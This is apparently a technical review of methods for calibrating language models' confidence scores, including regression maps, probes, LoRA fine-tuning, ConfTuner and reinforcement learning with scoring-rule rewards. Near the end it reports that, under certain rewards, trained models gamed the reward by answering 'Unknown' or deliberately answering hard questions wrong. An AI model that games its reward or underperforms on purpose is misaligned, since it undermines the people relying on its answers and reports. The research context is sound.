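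The richer predictor was a regression on the probabilities of all the options, the identity of the chosen option and the model's internal activations. Dey and colleagues fitted it to 4,393 graded BoolQ questions and, for ARC, to 2,126 questions from the easier part. They then projected it onto the raw score by fitting an isotonic map from the score to the predictor's output. This projection keeps as much of the predictor as an order-preserving function of the score can.

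On BoolQ, the richer predictor had a lower Brier score than its projection for all four models, by 0.0121 to 0.0169. A mapping error that shifted every one of a calibrated model's scores by 0.11 to 0.13 would raise its Brier score by the same amount. On ARC, the gain was 0.0101 for Qwen 2.5 3B and too small to distinguish from zero for the other three models. The projection did not clearly outperform an ordinary regression on the score for any model on either dataset.

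Activations account for only part of the gain. They clearly improved the Brier score over a predictor that used the option probabilities and the chosen option in two of the eight cases, both on BoolQ, by 0.0080 and 0.0113. The two probabilities for a yes/no question add up to 1, so the most obvious information missing from the score is which answer the model chose. A model that says yes too readily would be right less often when it says yes than when it says no with the same confidence. Users can correct for this bias without access to the weights.

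More inputs do not always improve a fitted predictor. With Qwen2.5-32B, projecting the predictor onto the score raised the Brier score by 0.0123 on BoolQ but lowered it by 0.0023 on ARC. The best possible predictor with more inputs is at least as good as the best one with fewer, but a fitted predictor has to learn how to use the extra inputs from limited data, and on ARC that data came from easier questions.

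### A separate map for each group

A simpler way to use more information is to sort the answers into groups, such as topics, and fit a separate regression to each. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, introduced this approach for language models after studying how calibration varies between groups. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored each answer by its agreement with repeated samples. The scores were close to calibrated overall, but while their calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

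Chen and colleagues use a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups, based on the model's internal representation of each question, and fit a separate isotonic regression to each group. The gains were largest on questions about who composed a song. For LLaMA-7B's agreement scores, a single isotonic regression reduced the Brier score from 0.293 to 0.170, and separate regressions reduced it to 0.135. (The published figures are twice as large because Chen and colleagues use Brier's original version of the score.) The single regression nearly doubled the estimated grouping loss, because merging scores can hide differences that the raw scores still showed. Separate regressions reduced that loss by 80%.

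Separate maps helped less on other questions. For Mistral-7B's agreement scores on birth years, a single map and separate maps both gave a Brier score of about 0.051. Separate maps also had no advantage on two sets of open-ended questions.

Separate maps can change the ranking of the answers, which a strictly increasing function of the score cannot do. Suppose a model's history answers with a score of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, and its arithmetic answers with a score of 0.7 are right 85% of the time. A single isotonic map can at best tie the two, while separate maps can rank the arithmetic answers higher. Each map still preserves the order within its group. In the minutes-and-hours example, giving the conversion questions a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1 would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 1 and reduce the squared error from 0.16 to zero.

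The order of the scores matters when a model should answer only the questions it is likely to get right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares such classifiers with an ideal one that always drops its wrong answers first, and concludes that a correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the gap unchanged. Closing the gap requires scores that rank the answers differently.

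Groups can also overlap, since a question about geography can also ask for a date. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) aims for calibration within every group on a list, including overlapping ones. It gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated on average.

Each additional group needs its own graded answers. Isotonic regression would need about 640 for eight groups, based on the Laya tutorial's figure of about 80 per group, so Platt scaling is probably the better choice for small groups.

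Sometimes one simple feature can identify wrong answers that the score rates highly. While checking corrected scores for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, Dey and colleagues found a group of 510 answers, all longer than 1,018 tokens, with an average raw confidence of 0.916 and an accuracy of 1.2%. The experiment capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and the 20 long answers they inspected had all stopped there without giving a final result. The raw score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which can be high even if the solution is unfinished. A rule that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens selects 498 of the test answers, and 99.2% of those are wrong. The rule needs only the token count, not activations or log-probabilities.

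### Fitting a map without grades for the new task

Regressions fitted to one task often work badly on another, as Ma and colleagues found with sets of word problems. The obvious solution is to grade some answers from the new task. Dey and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a probe's predictions in place of grades. They fit the probe to graded answers from the old task, ran it on ungraded answers from the new one, and fit an isotonic map from the raw scores to the probe's predictions. After that, correcting new scores requires only the map. This makes sense if the software that uses the scores accepts only a function of the original score, or if producing the predictions takes too much compute to do for every answer.

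They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with three kinds of change:

- **Difficulty:** from levels 1 and 2 of MATH to level 3.
- **Task:** from GSM8K to MATH.
- **Subject:** from general knowledge and history to science.

The probe had 500 graded questions from the old data, with eight answers to each, and the map had 500 ungraded questions from the new data. These are the average squared errors for Qwen2.5-3B on the new data:

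| Scores | Difficulty | Task | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.229 | 0.176 | 0.253 |
| Isotonic map, old grades | 0.210 | 0.185 | 0.122 |
| Separate maps for groups, old grades | 0.207 | 0.184 | 0.125 |
| Isotonic map, probe's predictions on new data | 0.196 | 0.165 | 0.116 |
| Isotonic map, new grades | 0.195 | 0.160 | 0.113 |
| The probe's own predictions | 0.139 | 0.148 | 0.074 |

When the task changed, a regression on the old grades made the scores worse. The map fitted to the probe's predictions did better and came close to one fitted to 250 graded questions from the new data. Across both models and all three changes, the probe-based map had 4.9% to 16.4% lower error than the isotonic map fitted to old grades. Separate maps for groups helped little here, perhaps because groups and maps learned from the old data do not suit the new data. The regression on old grades had to preserve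 the order of the scores, but removing this requirement changed the errors in the table by at most 0.003.

The probe's predictions had the lowest error in every column, since they can use information that the raw score lacks. The same was true of a second pass in which Qwen2.5-3B judged whether its own answer was true or false. After Platt scaling, this judgment had a squared error of 0.155 on the harder MATH problems, against 0.213 for the raw score and 0.197 for an isotonic map from the raw score fitted to the judgments. In a small timing test, the extra pass took 0.04 seconds per answer, while generating and scoring the answer took 11.2 seconds. Since the pass adds so little time, there is little reason to reduce the judgment to a function of the raw score.

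The probe only has to be right on average at each raw score for the map to be right. In the minutes-and-hours example, a probe that predicted 0.8 for every answer would produce the best possible map while missing every mistake. Dey and colleagues simulated three equally accurate probes. Two had errors that cancelled out at each score, and they produced almost perfect maps with 2,000 questions. The third was always 0.08 too high, and its map had an excess squared error of 0.0064 (0.08²). More ungraded questions would not reduce that error, and a user can't tell whether the probe has such a bias without grades from the new task.

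Other tests had mixed results. Dey and colleagues applied the method to a different score, one learned from GSM8K. Compared with isotonic regression on old grades, refitting the map on level-3 MATH problems lowered Llama's error by 0.0055 but raised Qwen's by 0.0008. In another test, they renamed the objects in counting problems, reordered the facts or added irrelevant ones. Isotonic regression on graded answers to problems altered in the same ways had a lower estimated error than their method for both models.

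Checking that a correction helps therefore still requires some grades from the new task. Dey and colleagues designed a statistical test that accepts a new score only if its squared error is clearly lower than the raw score's. The test accepted an improvement in 67% of trials with 250 graded questions and in 79% with 500. Across all trials, more than 99% of the accepted scores came from predictors with richer inputs than the raw score alone.

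### Lower error and better decisions

Suppose the loss is 1 for accepting a wrong answer, 0 for accepting a correct one, and 0.10 for reviewing an answer, which always catches mistakes. The expected loss from accepting an answer that is correct with probability *q* is 1 − *q*, so it is worth accepting answers with a confidence of at least 0.90.

Dey and colleagues applied this rule to Qwen2.5-3B's answers to level-3 MATH problems, using the score learned from GSM8K. With a map fitted to the easier problems, the rule accepted 73.0% of the answers without review. Refitting the map on ungraded level-3 problems changed the squared error only from 0.15117 to 0.15109, but the rule then accepted none of the answers, because the highest corrected score had dropped from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the cutoff.

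So many answers switched at once because the accepted answers, almost three quarters of the total, all scored between 0.9 and 0.900015 under the old map. If those scores had been accurate, the switch would hardly have changed the cost, because accepting and reviewing cost the same at 90% accuracy. But the probe overestimated accuracy by about 0.05 among the highest-scoring answers, so reviewing them probably cost less than accepting them. The new map switched them to review by shifting their scores by only 0.0005, which is far too little to correct the overestimate.

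Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out when errors in a score lead to worse decisions. Mapping error matters only if it puts the score on the wrong side of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.90, a score of 0.99 for answers that are right 92% of the time does no harm, because accepting them is still the right decision. A score of 0.92 for answers that are right 85% of the time adds 0.05 to the expected loss per answer, because the expected loss is 0.15 for accepting an answer and 0.10 for reviewing it.

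Information that the score leaves out matters most when the score is near the cutoff for review. Suppose that answers with an accurate score of 0.90 fall into two equal groups, one always right and the other right 80% of the time. Someone who can tell the groups apart accepts the first and reviews the second, which halves the average loss from 0.10 to 0.05. If the score is instead 0.50 and the groups are right 40% and 60% of the time, the gap between them is still 20 percentage points, but telling them apart changes nothing because both need review.

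A lower squared error therefore does not guarantee a lower cost. Qwen's calibrated judgments of its own answers had by far the lowest squared error on the harder MATH problems. At a review cost of 0.25, they also gave the lowest average cost of the scores Dey and colleagues compared, 0.191 per answer. But at a review cost of 0.10, using them cost 0.115 per answer, more than the 0.10 for reviewing every answer.

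If accuracy rises with the raw score, moving the cutoff works as well as correcting the score. For example, if answers with a raw score of 0.97 are right 90% of the time, someone who wants each accepted answer to have at least a 90% chance of being right can accept those scored 0.97 or higher. Dey and colleagues compared the two approaches on an already calibrated score, using the same graded answers for both. Choosing a cutoff on the original score gave a lower average penalty than choosing one on the corrected score in 23 of 24 settings, though they present this as a description of their data, not a formal test. A corrected score is still more convenient if the penalties change, because the new cutoff can be calculated directly from them.

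Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their analysis with six pretrained models on 14 sets of texts that may contain hate speech. The ECE of the raw scores predicted very poorly how much recalibration would improve decisions, but their estimate, which accounts for the cutoff, predicted the gain from isotonic regression well (*r*² = 0.88). None of the four other recalibration methods they tried, including Platt scaling, improved decisions more than isotonic regression. Separate corrections for groups did better than a single one, and fine-tuning the last layer of the model did better still but took more computation.

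## Fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral on graded answers

A fine-tuned model processes the question and answer again before it produces a new score, so it can separate two answers that had the same original score, which a regression on that score cannot do. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this with open-weight models in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, and later studies have reused it. Other researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to write out its confidence, but Kapoor and colleagues compared several designs and measured how many labels the training needs.

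### Training a model to predict its own grades

Kapoor and colleagues first had the model answer a large set of questions, always choosing the most probable next token. They graded multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. For open-ended questions, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers were equivalent. They then trained the model to predict the grade from the question and its answer.

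The grades contain errors. On five subjects that people also graded, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of the model's accuracy were off by 8.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4's estimates were off by 4.5 points, and estimates made by searching the answer for the exact reference text were off by 16.8. A grader that is too lenient teaches the model to be overconfident, and an ECE computed with the same grader would not reveal the overconfidence.

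Kapoor and colleagues compared three designs. The simplest is a probe, here a small neural network on the last layer's activations, with the model itself frozen. The LoRA design uses the same network but also trains the model. The last design drops the network and asks the model, "Is the proposed answer correct?", with "(i) no" and "(ii) yes" as the options. Its score is a trained version of P(True), with "ii" in place of "Yes".

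LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. In the notation of *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *A* and of rows in *B*, and *α* scales the change. Kapoor and colleagues used *r* = 8 and *α* = 32. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

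With the written question, training minimizes the log loss of the new score, as Platt scaling does. But Platt scaling can adjust only two numbers and has only the raw score as input. Suppose two answers both have a raw score of 0.8, and one is correct and the other wrong. A regression must give both the same new score, at best 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69 each. A model that has learned to distinguish the answers could give them 0.9 and 0.1, for a log loss of 0.11 each. Training therefore rewards the model for using the hidden information described in the previous section, which can improve the ranking as well as the calibration.

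A probe can also separate the two answers, but only if the last layer's activations already differ in a way that a small network can learn from a limited number of grades. Those activations mainly serve to predict the next token. LoRA also changes the layers below, so training can make information about correctness easier to read. The written question probably helps because the model can answer it to some extent before training, whereas a new network has to learn the whole task.

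### Results on MMLU

Kapoor and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. They took about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, including ARC and BoolQ, and held out 2,000 examples for temperature scaling. They tested the models on MMLU, which was not among the 16 datasets, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options.

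On multiple-choice MMLU, even the probe outperformed the untrained scores. On the open-ended version, only LoRA with the written question gave good results. Agreement among ten samples was fairly well calibrated there but discriminated very poorly. Verbalized confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker fine-tuning methods but was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Using a better model did not make up for the lack of training, since the untrained scores of Llama 3 models discriminated far less well than those of the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B.

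The study also applied temperature scaling to the scores from models without fine-tuning, so it compares fine-tuning directly with a simple regression. Temperature scaling cannot change how yes/no scores rank, so the better ranking had to come from fine-tuning.

Regression could have done better in the calibration comparison if the temperature had been fitted on the same datasets as the test. The same group's earlier workshop paper, *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), shows how much. For a version of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice MMLU, the answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.227. Fitting a temperature on other datasets raised it to 0.310, while fitting one on MMLU's own training questions lowered it to 0.125. Fine-tuning on other datasets gave 0.121. A single-parameter regression fitted on MMLU labels was therefore almost as well calibrated as a model fine-tuned on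 other datasets.

### Newer models and better probes

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, repeated the method on four newer models with the same 16 training datasets. They also applied temperature scaling to the untrained yes/no score. These are the results on open-ended MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects:

| Model | ECE, temperature only | ECE, fine-tuned | AUROC, temperature only | AUROC, fine-tuned |
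|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.279 | 0.088 | 0.475 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.278 | 0.094 | 0.565 | 0.693 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.194 | 0.108 | 0.508 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.295 | 0.229 | 0.555 | 0.563 |

For the first three models, fine-tuning turned a score that ranked answers poorly or not at all into a moderately good one. The AUROC column is more informative here. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 30% of these questions correctly, and temperature scaling cannot move a yes/no score across 0.5. Platt scaling fitted to some graded MMLU answers could probably have removed much of the ECE in the temperature column, but it could not have raised an AUROC of 0.475 to 0.709.

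The training seems to have had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 32B. On multiple-choice questions, its fine-tuned score had an ECE of 0.452 and an AUROC of 0.516, close to the untrained score's 0.440 and 0.521. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps for every model, and these may not have suited the largest one. The other three models also did worse on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, with AUROCs from 0.565 to 0.648.

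Fine-tuning can work on larger models, though. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on its own graded answers to MMLU questions and tested it on other MMLU questions. The untrained model's P(True) had an ECE of 0.200 and an AUROC of 0.584, while the fine-tuned score had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.788. This is an easier test than the one above because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

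Later work casts more doubt on the claim that frozen features are usually not enough. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a frozen model's answer is correct from how the model responds when its activations are perturbed. For each token of an answer, they pushed the last layer's activations, in five steps, in the direction that makes the token less likely. They recorded 75 features, such as how large a push it takes before a different token becomes the most probable. The classifier had a lower ECE than the fine-tuned models in all twelve combinations of model and test set, and a higher AUROC in ten. On multiple-choice MMLU, its AUROC ranged from 0.771 to 0.833.

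All 75 features come from the last layer's activations and the fixed matrix that turns them into token probabilities, so the information was already in the frozen model. Yet ordinary probes in the same experiments did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because of how they were built or trained. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe on the frozen model GLM-4.7-Flash had an ECE of 0.054, against 0.287 for verbalized confidence, though its advantage in ranking was not statistically significant. On a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, a probe on layer 18 improved both calibration and ranking. LoRA is therefore one way to extract this information, and a well-designed probe may do as well with less computation.

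### Keeping the tuned model close to the original

Training a model to grade answers can also change how it writes them. To limit this, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that measures how far the tuned model's token probabilities on the answer are from the original model's. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

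Averaged over the six models, the penalty lowered the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised the AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Training on the graded answers alone was enough to teach the models to rank answers, but it left them badly calibrated. Without a limit on how much it can change, a model may become overconfident on the training answers and remain so on new ones. Most of the error that the penalty corrected is of a kind that a regression can also correct, so anyone who trains without the penalty should at least fit a regression afterwards.

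Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained their models on the yes/no question without a penalty and got AUROCs of only 0.472 to 0.540 on open-ended MMLU. These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.702 above, so the two implementations probably differ in more than the penalty.

Even with the penalty, it is better to let the original model write the answers and use the tuned one only to score them. The answers then stay the same, as they do with a regression. In *Calibration-Tuning*, using the tuned model to both write and score the answers lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 47.0% and raised the ECE from 0.121 to 0.136. With LoRA, keeping both models available takes little extra memory, because the same program can switch the added matrices on and off.

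### How many labels the training needs

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the training on the chat versions of their three models with smaller sets of graded answers, down to 200. On open-ended MMLU, training on about 1,000 answers was enough to outperform the untrained scores and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. More answers continued to help, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

A regression needs far fewer graded answers than fine-tuning, about 50 in the tests by Ma and colleagues, because it only has to learn how far off the scores are, not which answers are wrong. Fine-tuning also takes more computation, roughly one to three GPU-days per run in this study. A regression is the sensible choice with 50 graded answers, but fine-tuning becomes worth trying with 1,000 if the raw scores rank answers poorly.

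### New subjects, formats and tasks

The training data contained almost no social science, but the tuned models did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. They also gave lower confidence than the untuned models to questions that have no known answer.

Changing the question format was harder. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not work well on open-ended ones. LoRA with the written question, trained on the same multiple-choice questions, worked well and even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended questions. *Calibration-Tuning* reports a similar result for Llama 2 13B Chat: training on multiple-choice questions improved the ECE on open-ended ones in all but one of MMLU's 57 subjects. In some subjects, though, the tuned model's confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the ECE improved because its confidence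 was lower overall.

Programming differed most from the training tasks, since the 16 training datasets contained no code. Kapoor and colleagues had three of their models attempt 62 easy programming problems and counted a solution as correct if it passed every test. They fitted a temperature on the original data for both the untrained and the fine-tuned scores.

| Model | Correct solutions | ECE, untrained → fine-tuned | AUROC, untrained → fine-tuned |
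|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.410 → 0.464 | 0.569 → 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 → 0.214 | 0.662 → 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 → 0.561 | 0.471 → 0.702 |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one. The counts are small, and the AUROC for Llama 2 7B depends on just two correct solutions. Still, it makes sense that ranking would transfer more easily than calibration, since the signs of a wrong answer may be similar across tasks even when the share of wrong answers is completely different.

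Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with far more data. They trained a Qwen3-8B model on graded MMLU answers from eight models and tested it on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, almost the same as the 0.895 of a model trained on TriviaQA itself, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained model. Fitting a regression to 5% of the TriviaQA answers then lowered the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC at 0.896. The two methods therefore work well together when the task changes, because the fine-tuned model still ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, and a regression on a modest number of new grades corrects the probabilities.

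### How much comes from the question alone

A model could learn to predict its grades without judging any answers. If it is usually wrong about organic chemistry, it only has to recognize organic chemistry questions and give them low scores. To test for this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original answers' grades. The grades no longer matched the answers, so the model could learn only from the questions.

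The resulting scores were about as good as a probe's but much worse than those of a model trained on the real answers. A small classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) also did about as well as the probe. Much of what a probe learns may therefore be which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a model can learn to score another model's answers, which fits this explanation because many questions are hard for both models.

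Xiao and colleagues trained models to predict their own success on MMLU, once from the question alone and once from the question and the response. The table gives the AUROC of each, and comparing the two shows roughly how much the response adds to the prediction.

| Model | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
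| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Since chance is 0.5, the question alone provided 78% to 86% of the improvement over chance. The share would probably be smaller on unfamiliar subjects, because these models could learn from the training data which MMLU subjects they were bad at. Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each subject and then averaged the results, which gives no credit for knowing that one subject is harder than another. This may partly explain why their figures are lower.

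Knowing which questions are hard helps in deciding which ones to pass to a human reviewer, whether or not the model has judged the answer, but it does not help in choosing among several answers to the same question. Only what the model has learned about the answers themselves can help with that choice, and this added 0.041 to 0.075 to the AUROC in these four models.

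## Training stated confidence with the Brier score

Kapoor and colleagues trained a score that a program has to read from the model's token probabilities. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the number the model writes after its answer, as in "Confidence: 80%", which any reader can see. Earlier attempts to train written confidence mostly gave the model target numbers to imitate, which researchers had to estimate, for example by sampling many answers to each question. ConfTuner needs only one graded answer per question.

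### A loss over every number the model could write

When the model is about to write its confidence, ConfTuner takes the logits of the tokens for 0 to 100, ignores the rest, and converts them into probabilities *q*₀ to *q*₁₀₀ that add up to 1. With *N* = 100 and *y* again the outcome (1 or 0), the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Each squared term is the Brier score the model would get for writing the number *i*, and the loss averages these scores over the numbers the model might write. Li and colleagues call this loss the tokenized Brier score.

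Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper applies to each term of the sum, so the expected loss is

$$E[\ell] = p(1-p) + \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(\frac{i}{N}-p\right)^2$$

The model's confidence affects only the second term, which is a weighted average of squared distances from *p*. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest value, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest to *p*.

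If *p* = 0.667, the first term is 0.222 whatever the model writes. Always writing 67 adds 0.000009, always writing 66 adds 0.000049, and always writing 100 adds 0.111, for a total of 0.333. A model that wrote 100 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise would state the right confidence on average, but its expected loss would be 0.444, twice the minimum. The loss therefore also discourages the model from varying the number it writes, which matters because a user normally sees only one answer.

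The training labels are only ones and zeros. If two thirds of the answers that the model cannot distinguish from one another are correct, the average loss on them is still lowest when it writes 67. Training may not reach this minimum, and Li and colleagues note that data quality, model architecture and optimization all affect the result.

### Results for three models

Li and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Training took about four minutes on four GPUs. Llama learned to state its confidence on the scale from 0 to 100, and the other two models learned to use a scale from 0 to 9. For Llama, the loss also included a term that kept its text close to the original model's, because without it the model sometimes repeated itself or left out the confidence.

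They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions and on four datasets not used in training: GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several unstated steps) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the averages over all five datasets, followed by some individual results.

| Model and questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
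| Llama, average | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen, average | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral, average | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.602 → 0.682 |
| Ministral, HotpotQA | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.511 → 0.584 |
| Ministral, StrategyQA | 0.281 → 0.182 | 0.513 → 0.515 |

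The averages include HotpotQA, where calibration improved most. On the four unseen datasets alone, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125 and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.658.

Qwen's calibration improved least. Before training, it answered 87% of GSM8K questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.131 was almost exactly what it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty. Training barely changed this ECE. Even on HotpotQA, the dataset Qwen was trained on, its ECE was still 0.421 after training, far from the minimum that the theory describes.

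On StrategyQA, training changed Ministral's confidence much as a regression would. Its scores ranked answers no better than chance before and after training, so the lower ECE came from lower confidence overall. But a regression would have left the answers unchanged, whereas Ministral's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.0%. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a few percentage points or less. Using the original model to write the answers would avoid this loss.

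Better ranking helps in choosing which answers to revise. Li and colleagues sent Llama's lowest-confidence answers to GPT-4o for revision. Choosing them by the tuned confidence gave up to 9.3% higher accuracy on HotpotQA than choosing the same number by the original confidence. Li and colleagues also used the tuned Llama to score GPT-4o's own answers.

### The missing comparison with a regression

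Li and colleagues compare ConfTuner with the original models, with averaging over three prompts, and with two other training methods, but they do not fit a regression to the original models' stated confidence. Their appendix asserts that traditional calibration methods "cannot be directly used" for verbalized confidence. But Gupta and Yang and colleagues both fitted isotonic regressions to stated numbers, as described earlier. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) did the same with several methods, fitting each to half of the graded answers and testing it on the other half:

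| Model and questions | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Without such a baseline, ConfTuner's lower ECE is weak evidence for fine-tuning, because a method that needs much less compute might have achieved the same. AUROC is better evidence, because it rose by at least 0.05 in ten of the fifteen combinations, and applying a strictly increasing function to the original score would have left it unchanged.

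A regression might still have done worse than ConfTuner on the unseen datasets. Before training, Llama answered 36% of the HotpotQA questions and 80% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so a regression fitted to HotpotQA would probably have lowered its confidence on GSM8K too much. ConfTuner, trained on HotpotQA, reduced the ECE on GSM8K from 0.190 to 0.128. Its results also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its ECE was 0.075 on GSM8K but 0.231 on HotpotQA, where the version trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.041.

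A regression on P(True) would have been a harder test for ConfTuner. The untrained Llama's P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, and on TriviaQA it ranked answers much better (0.775 against 0.682). Its ECE was 0.343, but Platt scaling with a positive slope could have lowered that without changing the ranking. So P(True) with a regression may work as well as ConfTuner on this model for someone who can see token probabilities and has some graded answers from the task.

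Two further experiments help explain where ConfTuner's gains come from. In the first, Li and colleagues froze Llama and trained only a copy of its output layer to predict confidence from the final hidden state. This classifier achieved most of ConfTuner's improvement, with an average ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656. Much of the information needed to predict confidence was already in the frozen model, as the better probes in the previous section also suggest.

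In the second, they asked the tuned Llama to state its confidence before answering. Its AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.674 when it answered first, and its ECE was also worse, at 0.177 compared with 0.108. The question alone thus accounted for about 82% of the AUROC's improvement over chance, within the range of 78% to 86% from Xiao and colleagues' MMLU results.

### Reinforcement learning with a log-score reward

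A proper scoring rule can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes an output, receives a reward for it and becomes more likely to write outputs that earn high rewards. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained models this way. If the model states a confidence *c*, the reward is ln *c* for a correct answer and ln(1 − *c*) for an incorrect one. For an answer that is correct with probability *p*, the expected reward is

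$$E[R] = p\ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$$

which is highest at *c* = *p*. The model writes a whole number from 0 to 10, so for *p* = 0.667 its best choice is 7, with an expected reward of −0.639 before rescaling. Writing 6 earns −0.646 and writing 9 earns −0.837. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the confidence just short of 0 and 1 when they compute the reward, so that it stays finite.

The model first writes its answer, which then stays fixed while training rewards only the confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen2.5-3B to write both the answer and the confidence with only a log or Brier reward, and its accuracy fell to at most 0.03% on every dataset. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier reward at the best confidence is −*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches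 its maximum of zero when the answer is either certainly right or certainly wrong. A certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce, so the model learned to give answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Adding 1 to the reward for each correct answer changes the expected reward to *p*², which always rises with the chance of being right. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model can then earn more reward by deliberately answering its harder questions wrong. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, accuracy on the hard questions was 9.6% with the doubled penalty, against 20.3% with the ordinary one. Accuracy on the easy questions fell proportionally less, from 63.2% to 53.0%.

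With the answers fixed, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method left accuracy almost unchanged for most models. They trained five models on TriviaQA and compared each with a probe on its hidden states:

| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Probe's ECE | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 0.015 | 0.850 |
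| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 0.019 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 0.099 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 0.030 | 0.869 |

A regression could not have produced these large gains in ranking. The probe had a lower ECE for all five models, while the trained models ranked answers better in every case except Gemma. This comparison is rough because the two methods scored sets of answers that differed in accuracy. For Qwen2.5 3B, 42% of the answers were correct in the reinforcement-learning test and 25% in the probe's. After training, this model had the highest AUROC and the highest ECE of the five, so it is a good candidate for adding a regression.

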